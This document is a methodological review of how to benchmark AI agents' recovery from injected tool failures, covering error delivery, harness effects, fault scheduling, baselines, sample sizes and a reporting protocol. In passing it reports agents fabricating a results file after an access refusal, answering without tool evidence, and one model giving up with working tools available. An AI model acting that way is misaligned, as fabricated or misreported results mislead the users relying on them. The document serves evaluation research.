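Each message in a conversation with an agent has a role, which marks it as a user's request, a model's reply or tool call, or a tool's result. To isolate the effect of delivery, Woo and colleagues kept the error text fixed and varied four things: whether the error stayed in the tool result or moved to a note in a user message, whether a sentence of guidance accompanied it, whether the failed call and its result stayed in the conversation, and whether the note opened a new user turn.

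The guidance depended on the type of error. For a transient error, it read, "This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." So with guidance, the test measures whether a model follows correct instructions, not whether it can diagnose the failure.

The first experiment used 60 invented scenarios, such as checking a flight's status or tracking a parcel. The table shows how often each model repeated the call after a transient error.

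| Model | Default form | Guidance added to the tool result | Note with guidance, failed call removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 43% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 8% | 100% |

In the default form, Llama would rank far above the other models, but in the last form every model scores 100%. In the middle column, the same sentence in the same place fixes the problem for one model and does almost nothing for another.

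Llama's lead in the default form doesn't show better judgement, since it apparently called the tool again whatever the error was. When an error was impossible to fix, such as a refused permission, Llama stopped only 2% of the time, while the other five models always stopped. A test with only transient faults would have scored Llama's repeated retrying as excellent recovery.

Moving the error also made some models less likely to stop when they should. Without guidance, the note made all six models retry transient errors at least 95% of the time, but Qwen2.5 7B stopped after only 30% of unfixable errors, down from 100%. Guidance fixed this for Qwen but not for Llama 3.1 8B, which stopped in none of 60 cases even when told "Do not call any tool again." Llama stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the failed call stayed in the conversation and a new user message followed it.

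A second experiment covered 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found the same problem in a much larger Llama:

| Form of the error | Llama 3.3 70B stops correctly |
|---|---|
| Default | 95% |
| Note with guidance, failed call removed | 2% |
| Note with guidance in a new turn, failed call kept | 100% |

The 2% is an artefact of the software, since this model stops reliably when the harness doesn't alter the conversation. Woo and colleagues chose the last form for their recovery software. That form's advantage over removing the failed call comes almost entirely from the Llama models. Without the two affected Llama models, the average difference was at most 0.2 points.

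### Does better delivery complete more tasks?

Woo and colleagues built the chosen form into an inference engine, the program that runs a model and converts each conversation into the model's input. The engine has to detect an error and infer its type from the text. The researchers then compared results with the feature on and off.

On ToolMaze's single-route tasks, the added text raised success on explicit faults by 14.2 points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two with 32 and 70 billion. For the small models, nearly all of the gain came from transient faults, where success rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. The larger models also improved on permanent faults, from 51% to 62%, which on these tasks means they correctly stopped more often. As with ToolMaze's own warning prompt, much of the apparent inability was default behavior that text could change.

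The gain might have been larger if the engine had recognised more errors. It attached the right guidance to only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and the wrong guidance to 3.9%. A version of the harness that was given the exact type of each injected fault scored 16.8 and 18.5 points higher than the engine in the two groups of models, even though it put the guidance in the tool result, which had generally worked less well. Evaluators can't expect a real harness to match that, because it wouldn't be given the fault types.

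On Kraishan's 24 longer tasks, the feature made no measurable difference, with changes of −1.1 and +0.5 points. One likely reason is that only a missing tool had clearly lowered recovery on these tasks, and the engine adds no guidance for that fault. The version with knowledge of the fault types didn't help here either.

Delivery also affected whether agents invented results. In a small test with the coding agent Qwen Code, a data service refused access because the request had no token. With the feature off, two Qwen3 models wrote a results file in 5 of 12 runs, though its contents could only have been made up. With it on, they reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote the file. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the fabrication rate evidently depends on more than the model.

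Inference engines can cause even larger differences by accident. On ToolMaze runs with no injected faults, Llama 3.3 70B passed 82% in one engine and 24% in llama.cpp, using the same type of compressed weights in both. On Kraishan's tasks, llama.cpp couldn't parse many of Llama 3.1 8B's tool calls, and two other engines rejected conversations in which the model had made several calls in one turn. These errors ended between 120 and 137 runs in each engine. An evaluator who looked only at final scores would have blamed the model for these software failures.

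### Advice that helps one model and harms another

The effect of recovery advice in Gupta's AgentFaultBench also depended on the model. In the main experiment, an agent that tried to finish with steps missing received one of two messages. The neutral message invited it to take another turn. The other listed the missing steps and told the agent to "report incomplete" if any step remained blocked.

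GPT-4o mini lost 8.33 points with this advice. In 20 pairs of runs, it succeeded with the neutral message and failed with the advice; in 2 pairs, the reverse happened. Those 20 failures all involved rate limits of one or five seconds. Each time, the agent still had six working tools but called none of them and reported that it couldn't finish. The instruction about blocked steps may well be the cause, but the advice contained several other instructions. The results for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 were inconclusive. The nine tasks come from only three families, so even the result for GPT-4o mini may not hold for other kinds of work.

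Bad advice can hurt stronger models too. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol did worse with advice in 17 pairs of runs and better in none, and all 17 came during a burst of server errors.

Gupta later revised the advice and added information about which operations had actually happened. The table shows the number of correct final states out of 96 planned runs per condition.

| Model | Neutral message | Revised advice |
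|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 72 | 82 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83, with one result missing | 84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84 | 84 |

Only GPT-4o mini had room to improve. In five of its extra successes, the harness had received the number of a newly created issue and hidden it from the agent. Some of the gain may therefore come from the harness passing on the missing facts. If the service's reply had never reached the harness, the harness would have had no number to pass on.

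A better harness can shrink the gap between a weak and a strong model. An evaluator who tunes the harness's advice on one model may also handicap another.

### Two models in three agent stacks

Iannillo and colleagues used MCP-Injector to vary both the model and the framework. They ran 25 tasks with two sizes of OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks: the planning loop from the MCP-Bench benchmark, the OpenAI Agents SDK, and LangChain. Each combination of task, model and framework ran three times with faults and three times in each of the two fault-free conditions, for 1,350 runs in total. A model judge scored the answers out of 10.

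Faults lowered the average score from 8.08 to 3.23, but most agents had no way to recover. Each fault covered every tool, and 99.5% of the faults that fired were permanent. In a typical run, every call failed, so switching tools couldn't help. Reporting the failure honestly didn't help much either. One agent explained that it couldn't query a map tool and offered another approach, and the judge gave it 0 on every measure. By contrast, an agent that converted units from memory without calling a tool scored 9.3 for task completion. The drop in scores therefore mostly reflects how much each task depended on its tools, rather than how well agents recovered. Scores fell by 19% on unit conversion and 97% on a task that needed live data about games.

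The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, with an estimated difference of −0.009 (95% interval −0.39 to +0.37). Since the agents kept about 0.40 of their score overall, that interval allows for the larger model keeping almost nothing or nearly twice as much as the smaller one. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude a modest effect and that both models come from one family. The claim in their title is too strong for this evidence. A larger model also has little chance to show better recovery when every tool is down.

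Behaviour differed more clearly between stacks. None of them retries a failed tool call by itself, so the model chose the next step after each failure. The table combines both models.

| Stack | Calls another tool | Repeats the same tool | Stops calling tools | Faults per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench loop | 68% | 21% | 11% | 8.6 |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% | 2.3 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% | 1.8 |

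The MCP-Bench loop prompts the model for a new list of tools every round and continues until the model outputs an explicit stop signal. In the other two stacks, the run ends when the model replies without calling a tool. The same two models therefore switched tools twice as often in MCP-Bench as in the other stacks. An evaluator who saw only the MCP-Bench runs might have described gpt-oss as unusually persistent.

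It is less certain whether a stack also protects the final answer. Faults lowered LangChain's scores by 4.26 points. The MCP-Bench loop lost 0.93 points more, with an interval that almost reaches zero, and the OpenAI Agents SDK lost 0.84 more, which could be chance. In 14 of 150 LangChain runs, the agent gave a plausible answer with almost no evidence from tools, compared with 4 for the MCP-Bench loop and 9 for the OpenAI Agents SDK. Tool failures barely affect an answer given from memory, so LangChain's small advantage may come partly from agents that ignored their tools.

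### Dividing the credit

If an evaluator runs every model in every harness, a simple formula can separate their contributions. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a benchmark of medical tasks, writes the score of model m in harness h as

score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

where μ is the overall average, αₘ is how far the model's average lies from μ, and βₕ is the same for the harness. The term γₘₕ measures how well the two suit each other, and ε is variation between repeated runs.

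Suppose two models are each booking the Lisbon flight when the search returns a temporary 503 error. The first model's harness passes the error to the model, while the second model's harness retries the search three times.

| | Passes the error on | Retries automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 90% |
| Model B | 80% | 90% |

The average score is 77.5%. Each model's average is 7.5 points from it, and each harness's average is 12.5 points from it. After accounting for both, the score for each combination of model and harness is still off by 7.5 points, which is the effect of the pairing. Squaring these three differences and dividing each square by their total attributes 21% of the variation to the model, 58% to the harness and 21% to the pairing. But Model B has its 30-point lead only in the first harness, which passes errors on. If the second harness had also done so and produced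 the same results, the model's share would have been 100%.

Shares like these depend on which models and harnesses the evaluator chose, which helps explain why Li found that the harness had almost no effect. With each of the four harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes, Codex CLI and a minimal one), between 26% and 30% of runs contained a duplicate write. The harness accounted for 3% of the explained variation on faults that an agent could resolve by checking, and none on the others. Li had given the harnesses the same tools and instructions, which removes some of their usual differences. The harnesses also can't have been silently retrying timed-out writes, because duplicates would then have been common after a lost reply, as they were when Li deliberately added automatic retries.

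Studies of general ability, without injected faults, give a similarly wide range:

- *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 53% of the variation among coding agents to the model, 38% to the harness and 9% to the pairing. Among a smaller set in which each model ran in at least two harnesses, the model's share is 81%, but the interval runs from 54% to 93%.
- In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, moving one model to another harness added 11.0 points out of 100, while changing the model within a harness added 5.1 to 6.0.
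- *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that a change of harness can reverse the order of models within a benchmark.

A recovery rate measured in one harness applies to the model with that harness's prompt, retry settings and error text. If two models ran under identical conditions and the log shows that both received the error, the evaluator can attribute a difference in their recovery rates to the models, but only under those conditions. To call the difference a general property of the models, the evaluator needs to see it again in other harnesses.

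Some differences between models hold across harnesses. Li tested cases where a write had taken effect but the agent received a timeout or error. Gemini 3.8 Flash created duplicates in 12% of runs in the minimal harness, 8% in Copilot CLI and 16% in Hermes, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 0%, 2% and 0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse in every harness that ran both models, so the difference very probably comes from the models. If each model had run only in its own company's product, the gap could have come from either the model or the software.

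## How can injections be designed so that models are compared fairly?

Running two models in the same harness removes one source of unfairness, but agents still choose their own tool calls and so partly determine which failures they meet. An evaluator can control most of this variation through the design of the injections, and needs enough runs to distinguish the remaining differences from chance.

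### Agents that make more calls meet more faults

When every call has the same chance of failing, an agent that makes more calls is more likely to meet a fault. At the 17.5% failure rate in ReliabilityBench's medium profile, an agent that makes 5 calls meets at least one fault in 62% of runs, and one that makes 10 calls does so in 85%. The second agent may simply be more careful. In the Lisbon booking, an agent that searches, holds and confirms makes three calls and meets at least one fault 44% of the time. If it also rechecks the fare and reads the booking back, it makes five calls, and the chance rises to 62%.

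Retries add to the problem because each one is another chance to fail. In ReliabilityBench, Reflexion agents made 1.8 extra calls after a fault and met 52 faults in total, while ReAct agents made 1.2 extra calls and met 47. Some of the additional faults probably came from the extra calls.

Suresh Babu and Agrawal acknowledge that a fixed failure rate per step exposes longer tasks to more faults. With live models, the length of a run also depends on the agent. In the MCP study by Iannillo and colleagues, the larger gpt-oss model received an average of 4.6 faults per run and the smaller one 3.9. The larger model also completed a smaller share of its runs with injected faults, 91.1% compared with 95.6%. The experiment can't show whether it handled faults worse or just met more of them.

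The same study also has the opposite problem, since no fault fired in 55 of its 450 fault runs. In 17 of those 55, the agent answered without calling any tool. Leaving out the 55 runs increases the average drop in task scores from 60% to 67%.

To compare models fairly, a benchmark can give each one the same number of faults at the same places in the task, for example one fault per run, on the first flight search. Defining the place by the task works better than using a step number, because the third call may be a search for one agent and a payment for another. *Beyond Function Calling* computes each fault from the task, the tool, the call's position and a seed, and keeps the same schedule whether or not the agent gets hints.

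The model's name must not be an input to that computation. Suresh Babu and Agrawal describe their fault schedules as matched, but they list the recovery method among the inputs to each fault's seed. If their code follows that description, two methods get faults at the same average rate but different faults on the same task. This favours neither method, but it adds noise that a shared schedule would remove.

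An evaluator who still uses random faults should publish the average number of faults per run for each model.

### Luck in how long a fault lasts

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a timeout, network error or locked database clears on each retry with probability 0.5, so an agent that retries up to three times gets past the error 87.5% of the time. If two agents behave identically and each retry once, their results will differ on about half of the tasks by chance.

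*Bench2Robust* objects to random failures in general, because blind retrying looks like skill if the fault vanishes by chance, and a sensible retry can fail if the fault persists by chance. Its framework therefore assigns each run to one of three scenarios. In the first, the original tool stays usable, so retrying can work. In the second, the injector blocks one route for the whole run, and the agent has to switch to another. In the third, it blocks every route, and the agent should stop.

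This only partly removes luck, because 40% of calls to the unblocked tools still get a random fault. The framework limits these faults to five per run and two in a row on the same tool, so a third attempt always gets through. The published success rates leave out the scenario where every route is blocked, since the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping.

An evaluator can remove the remaining variation by specifying in the task how long the failure lasts. For the Lisbon search, the first two searches might return a 503 and the third might work, whichever model is running. An agent that gives up after one retry would then always fail, and one that retries twice would always succeed.

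### Agents that take another route

The evaluator can attach the fault to the whole group of equivalent tools, as Zhu and colleagues do in ToolMaze, so that agents that start with a different search tool also encounter it. Some agents will still miss the fault because they skip the search or make a mistake before reaching it.

A recovery rate should exclude runs in which the agent never encountered the injected fault, as Kraishan did with 226 of 1,536 fault runs, but the remaining runs can then cover different tasks for each model. Suppose Model A encounters the fault on 95 of 100 tasks and Model B on only 60, because B often fails early on long tasks. B's recovery rate then covers mostly short tasks, where recovery may be easier.

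Three figures together show this: each model's exposure rate, its success over all planned runs, and its recovery rate on the tasks where both models encountered the fault. If B has the higher recovery rate across all exposed runs but not on the shared tasks, its lead came from differences in which tasks exposed each model to the fault.

*RITE* (Zhang et al.) starts every model from the same point in a recorded run. This avoids the problem, but each model then continues from a history it didn't produce.

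### Tasks that each model solved without a fault

Many evaluators inject faults only into tasks that the model has already solved in a clean run. This avoids counting a model that can't book a flight at all as failing to recover, but it can make the comparison unfair because each model gets its own set of tasks.

In SSCBench, He and colleagues selected tasks this way. The five models qualified on 18 to 22 of the 30 cases for the fault that puts a wrong option into a shop order, and on 26 to 30 for the other three faults.

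An invented example shows how much the selection can matter. A benchmark has 50 short and 50 long tasks. Two models respond to faults identically, recovering on 80% of short tasks and 40% of long ones. Without faults, both models solve all the short tasks, but Model A also solves 40 of the long ones, while Model B solves none of them.

| Tasks included | Model A recovers | Model B recovers |
|---|---|---|
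| Those the model itself solved | 56 of 90 (62%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Those both models solved | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

Model B appears 18 points better because it never qualified for the hard tasks. The evaluator should therefore also report results on the tasks that all models solved. He et al. ran such a check on their finding that agents differ in when they see evidence against a false value, and the differences remained.

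The shared set favours easy tasks and shrinks with every model added. If five models each solved a random 70% of tasks, only 17% of the tasks would remain, though the tasks real models solve overlap more than that. These changes to the set can also alter an old ranking without any new runs of the old models. Publishing success over all tasks as well gives readers a figure that doesn't depend on which other models were tested.

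### Why a second clean run is the right baseline

A model that solved a task once may fail it on the next attempt with nothing broken. If pᵢ is its chance of solving task i, then among the tasks it solved once, the share it should solve again is

repeat rate = Σ pᵢ² / Σ pᵢ

The repeat rate, which is the chance that a model solves a task again after solving it once, equals pass^2 divided by pass^1. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. Its completion rate is 70% and its repeat rate is 79%. If the evaluator selects the tasks it solved once and injects a fault that does nothing, the model will succeed on about 79% of them. The harmless fault would seem to lower the success rate by 21 points if the evaluator used 100% as the baseline. The repeat rate is 100% only if the model always solves any task it can solve at all.

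A second clean run of each task measures the repeat rate directly. The first clean run can't also serve as the baseline, because tasks were selected only if it succeeded on them.

The choice of baseline can change which model appears to recover better, as the table shows for two of Kraishan's non-reasoning models. Recovery here means ending in the same state as a clean run.

| Model | Fault run matches a clean run | Two clean runs match | Difference |
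|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.3% | 84.4% | −16.1 points |
| DeepSeek | 42.1% | 41.7% | +0.4 points |

Claude leads by 26 points on the raw recovery score, but when each model is compared with its own baseline, Claude lost 16 points and DeepSeek lost none. The raw lead clearly reflects consistency more than recovery. This doesn't make DeepSeek the better choice, because an agent whose clean runs rarely agree can't lose much agreement when failures are injected. The DeepSeek baseline also comes from just two clean runs on each of 24 tasks.

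Baselines also help when the score is plain completion. About half of the 4.4-point gap between the two gpt-oss models under faults was already there without faults, when the larger model completed 96.9% of runs and the smaller one 99.1%. Faults lowered the larger model's completion rate by 5.8 points and the smaller one's by 3.6. The 2.2-point difference between these drops has a 95% interval from −3.0 to +7.5, so it could easily be chance.

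*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checks its own method with a "null test", which compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A recovery evaluator can do the same by entering one model twice under different names. If one entry clearly wins, something is wrong with the analysis.

### The same error text, limits and instructions

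The form of an error can change which model retries, so every model should get the same text on the same task, and evaluators should use the log to confirm that it arrived. In AgentFaultBench, Gupta found that all 325 feedback messages with recovery advice and 329 of the 330 neutral ones appeared in the input of a model call that returned.

The injector should add nothing that the model can see except the failure itself. MCP-Injector tags its responses with a header so that logging software can separate artificial faults from real ones. If a harness passed that header to the model, the model could tell that the failure was part of a test.

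Step limits can decide many of the results. In Kraishan's experiment, 23.2% of clean runs reached the limit of 15 calls, as did 31.7% of runs in which a tool rejected a renamed parameter. An agent that needed 16 calls counts the same as one that would never have recovered. The evaluator can set the limit well above what clean runs need, and should publish how often each model reaches it.

How much a model can do within a time limit also depends on the hardware. Iannillo and colleagues ran both gpt-oss models on consumer Apple computers with a limit of 3,000 seconds per task. Under faults, the larger model failed to finish 20 runs, 18 of them because of timeouts, while the smaller model failed to finish 10. A faster server might have removed much of that difference. A limit on tool calls and output tokens is fairer, with a generous time limit to catch runs that hang.

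Equal limits on recovery attempts matter even when no model is involved. In Suresh Babu and Agrawal's tests, replanning from scratch beat plain retries when each had a single recovery attempt, but did slightly worse in the main experiment. The two experiments also used different fault rates, so the limit may not fully explain the reversal.

Prompts also affect recovery scores. Kraishan's system prompt tells agents to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaves unexpectedly. ToolMaze's standard prompt has no such line, and adding a stronger warning to it raised scores a lot. Recovery rates from the two experiments therefore can't be compared. Publishing the full prompt lets readers notice such differences, and publishing the harness's retry settings shows them which faults the model never had to handle.

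Sampling settings can differ between models in the same study. He and colleagues ran the two DeepSeek models at temperature 0 with reasoning switched off, and the GPT and Claude models at their default settings. Using defaults is reasonable because most customers use them, but then every model should run at its defaults.

Some failures come from the interface. In Kraishan's experiment, DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote tool calls into its ordinary text in an average of 1.8 turns per run, and the harness never ran them. The evaluator should count such calls separately because they are weak evidence of how well a model recovers.

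### A private set of error wordings

Once a benchmark's faults are public, developers can train models on them, and *Bench2Robust* shows that such training works. It used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on injected failures. Success under faults on unseen retail tasks rose from 20.1% to 26.4%, while success without faults stayed at about 64%. Gains were smaller on airline tasks (2.7 points) and a function-calling benchmark (1.5 points).

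Better recovery after training is welcome if it carries over to other failures. The smaller gains suggest that part of the improvement was specific to retail, but these tests can't measure how much a model benefits from having seen particular error messages.

An evaluator can test whether a model has learned particular error phrases by writing several wordings of each error and keeping some private. A public version of a rate-limit error might read "Too many requests, retry after 30 seconds", and a private one "Quota reached. Wait 30 seconds before calling again." Both must carry the same information, or the private set will be harder. Each task should use the same wording for every model, with public and private wordings spread evenly over easy and hard tasks. If only one model's recovery rate drops on the private wordings, that model has probably learned the public phrases.

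### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose one model truly recovers from 60% of faults and another from 50%. The evaluator wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the two models run on separate, independent tasks, the number of exposed runs each model needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.5, n is about 385 per model.

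Running both models on the same tasks usually needs far fewer. A task that both models pass, or both fail, gives no information about which is better. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired pass-or-fail results, therefore looks only at the tasks on which they disagree. If d is the share of such tasks and δ is the difference between the two recovery rates, a formula that Connor published in 1987 gives

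n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

If the models disagree on a fifth of the tasks, with 15% going to the better model and 5% to the other, n is about 155. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses a slightly simpler version that gives 150. The saving shrinks as disagreement grows:

| Share of tasks on which the models disagree | Shared tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 155 |
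| 30% | 234 |
| 40% | 312 |
| 50% | 391 |

At 50%, the rate two unrelated models with these recovery rates would produce, pairing saves nothing. Random fault durations move a test towards 50% because they make even identical agents disagree.

Across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns of a common mistake with standard calculators, some of which give the sample size for unpaired groups. Users who multiply that size by one minus the correlation between the models get half the correct number. For rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, they would plan for 515 questions instead of 1,028.

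Each of the 155 tasks counts only if both models encounter the injected fault. If each model independently misses the fault on 10% of tasks, both encounter it on 81%, so the evaluator has to start with 192 tasks.

Most recovery benchmarks have far fewer tasks per fault. Kraishan used 24. If two models each ran 24 tasks once and their results differed on a fifth of them, that would be about five tasks. Even if all five favoured the same model, a split that uneven would occur by chance 6% of the time, so it would not be significant at the 5% level. Running each task more times can make smaller differences detectable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a calculation by Miller in which extra responses to each question lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

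Comparing how much the fault lowers each model's score takes more tasks than comparing recovery rates, up to about twice as many, because the clean runs add noise.

### Repeated runs of one task are not independent

If an evaluator runs 48 tasks eight times each, the total of 384 runs looks like enough for the unpaired comparison. But a model that gets past the fault in one run of the Lisbon booking will probably do so in the next, so the second run adds less information than a new task would. The usual correction is the design effect,

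design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of runs per task and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the runs of one task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With eight runs per task and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 4.5. The 384 runs are then worth about 85 independent ones.

When both models run the same tasks, the relevant ICC is that of the difference between their scores. Difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out, so this ICC is often small, but even a small value matters when clusters are large. Kotawala compared two neighbouring models on a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to separate the models. The ICC within subjects was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject it raised the requirement to 13,621, more than the benchmark has. Most of the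 gap between the models came from a few subjects, so the result depended heavily on which subjects the benchmark included.

Tasks built from one template also form a cluster. In AgentFaultBench, recovery advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success by 8.33 points. Gupta randomly reversed the sign of each task's difference to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in either direction. Treating the nine tasks as independent gave a probability of 1.6%, while grouping them into their three families gave 25%. Three families allow only eight combinations of signs, and the two most extreme make up a quarter of them, so the grouped test could not have given a probability below 25%, however large the effect. Adding families would therefore have helped more than adding runs.

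A common way to get a reliable confidence interval is the clustered bootstrap. The evaluator draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each drawn task together, and recalculates the difference between the models. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of tool interfaces for agents, uses 2,000 resamples and pairs its results by task, fault and model. It had only eight task clusters for testing whether models respond differently to an interface, so it uses that analysis to aid interpretation and draws no firm conclusion from it.

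Evaluators often skip these corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A published margin of ±5 points should then be between about ±8 and ±12.5.

### Many comparisons and missing runs

Comparing five models with each other takes ten tests, and each test is another chance for a false positive. The strictest correction divides the 5% significance level by ten, which raises the number of shared tasks needed in the example from 155 to about 264. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, offers less strict corrections and applies them to every pair, so a researcher using it can't test all ten pairs and correct only for the three that looked interesting.

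Some runs are also lost, sometimes to the same kinds of failure that the benchmark simulates. Kraishan dropped two models because repeated rate limits from their provider left them with no completed runs. Counting a lost run as a failure would penalize the model for its provider's outage, but excluding it can bias the comparison if outages are more common on long tasks.

Gupta's AgentFaultBench is a good example of how to handle missing results. The main experiment planned 1,944 runs, and 65 ended with an unknown result. For GPT-4.1, 188 of 216 pairs were complete, with three wins for the advice, one loss and 184 ties, a difference of +1.06 points. Gupta then filled in the missing results in the ways least and most favourable to the advice, which gave a range from −4.63 to +11.11 points. This range shows that the missing runs matter more than the four pairs that differed.

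### A protocol for comparing models

1. Choose tasks from as many unrelated families as possible. For each combination of task and fault, write down whether the agent can still finish and which responses count as correct.
2. Set the smallest difference worth detecting, and calculate the number of shared tasks from a pilot estimate of how often the models disagree. Allow for missed faults, clustering and the number of pairs.
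3. Put one fault in each fault run. Fix its place by the stage of the task, attach it to every equivalent tool, and fix how many calls or simulated seconds it lasts.
4. Write public and private wordings of each error with the same information, and give every model the same wording on the same task.
5. Use one harness with the same tools, prompt, retry settings and limits for every model. Run the faults both with and without a short warning in the prompt.
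6. Test the injector, then enter one model twice to check that the analysis finds no difference.
7. Run every model on every task twice without a fault and at least once with each fault. Mix the models and conditions in random order, so that a provider's bad afternoon doesn't fall on one model.
8. Log every call, whether the fault fired, the exact text the model received, and the reason the run ended.
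9. Score completed recoveries, correct stops and false reports separately, using the final state and the log wherever possible.
10. Compare the models on all tasks, on the tasks where all of them met the fault, and on the tasks that all of them solved in the first clean run. Use the second clean run as the baseline.
11. Calculate intervals by resampling whole tasks, or whole families if the tasks share a template. Correct for the number of pairs, and give the range that the missing runs allow.

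The published report should then include these figures:

- planned, finished and unknown runs for each model
- exposure rate and average number of faults per run, by model and fault
- completion rate and repeat rate in clean runs
- success under fault over all planned runs
- recovery rate over exposed runs, split into completed tasks and correct stops
- the rate of false final reports
- the same scores on the tasks that all models solved, with the number of those tasks
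- wins, losses and ties for each pair of models, with the difference and its interval
- the number of tasks and task families behind each comparison
- the number of shared tasks divided by the number needed to detect the observed difference, which Kotawala calls the resolution ratio (100 tasks where 155 are needed gives 0.65, and a value below 1 means the benchmark is too small for that gap)
- the share of runs that each limit ended, by model
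- recovery rates on public and private wordings
- model versions, dates, sampling settings, full prompts, public error texts and every automatic retry in the harness

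## Do scores on injected failures predict behaviour with real ones?

Researchers do not yet know how well recovery scores predict what agents do when tools fail in everyday use. To find out, they would have to score agents on injected faults and then observe the same agents in everyday use. The experiments described so far do only the first. The indirect evidence comes from tests on real servers, logs of which errors occur, and agents trained on one set of faults and tested on another.

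### Errors on live servers

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 models on 1,000 tasks that use 36 real MCP servers. The servers return their own rate limits, mismatched schema versions and temporary error codes, and no failures are injected. An automated diagnosis then assigns each failed run one main cause from a list of 11.

Failed error recovery was the main cause of 10.3% of about 6,900 failures, with a range from 3.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 18.8% for GLM-4.7. Stopping too early (18.7%) and misunderstanding the task (15.1%) were more common causes. Failed recovery was therefore the main cause of failure in roughly 3.6% of all 20,000 runs. That is small compared with the 28 points that Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost in ToolMaze when each task had one temporary error.

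The 10.3% leaves out every error that an agent recovered from, so it is not a failure rate for recovery. It may also miss some failed recoveries, because an agent that gave up after an error could appear under early stopping instead.

Four models appear in both benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison between injected and real errors. The last column shows each model's failed tasks multiplied by the share that the diagnosis attributed to poor recovery.

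| Model | Share of clean score kept in ToolMaze (explicit transient faults, no warning) | Failed recoveries per 1,000 MCP-Atlas tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 11 to 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 79% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 11 to 16 |

The ranges allow for any pass rate between 67.6% and 76.8%, the span of those two models' tier.

ToolMaze's scores suggested that Claude would have the most trouble with real errors, but it did about as well as GPT-5.5. The scores with the warning prompt fit the live results better: Claude kept 98% of its clean score, Gemini 92% and GLM-5.1 87%. With only three models, though, that match could easily be due to chance. The models may also have encountered different errors in MCP-Atlas, because each chose its own calls and live servers change from day to day.

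### Random failures in Gaia2

The failures in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) come from a random number generator, although Woo and colleagues list it with the live environments. The benchmark simulates a smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. In its "Noise" version, tools fail at random or change their signatures while irrelevant events, such as spam emails, arrive. By default, each tool has a 0.1 probability of failing and 10 random events occur per minute, according to *ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying platform.

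Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2% with no noise, 35.0% with low noise, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at the highest. These percentages match 50, 56, 38 and 13 successes in 160 scenarios. The fall from 50 to 38 could be chance, since a gap that large would occur about 13% of the time if noise had no effect. The fall to 13 is too large to be chance, but it is weak evidence about recovery because the highest level increases both tool errors and interruptions.

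Real failures also happened during these tests. When a model's provider had an outage or imposed a rate limit, Froger and colleagues paused the simulated clock so that the agent lost no time. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it removes a kind of failure that a real user would have to wait out.

### Which errors occur, and which do benchmarks inject?

*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed count of error types. The researchers ran agents on nine public benchmarks, many of which use MCP servers or shared workspaces, and logged 177,700 tool results, of which 24,510 were errors. The table compares the mix of these errors with the medium profile of ReliabilityBench.

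| Fault | Share of logged errors | Share of ReliabilityBench faults |
|---|---|---|
| Server or gateway unavailable | 33.6% | 0% |
| Refused login or permission | 17.9% | 0% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25% |
| Missing resource | 10.5% | 0% |
| Invalid argument | 10.2% | 0% |
| Unspecified failure | 8.3% | 0% |
| Rate limit | 4.5% | 25% |
| Network connection | 0.3% | 0% |
| Damaged or out-of-date data | Not counted | 50% |

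Errors made up 13.8% of tool results in the log, close to the rates benchmarks use (10% in Gaia2 and 17.5% in ReliabilityBench), but the mix of errors was very different. Timeouts were about three times as common as rate limits in the log, whereas ReliabilityBench injects the two equally often. Server errors and refusals made up more than half of the errors in the log, and ReliabilityBench's medium profile includes neither.

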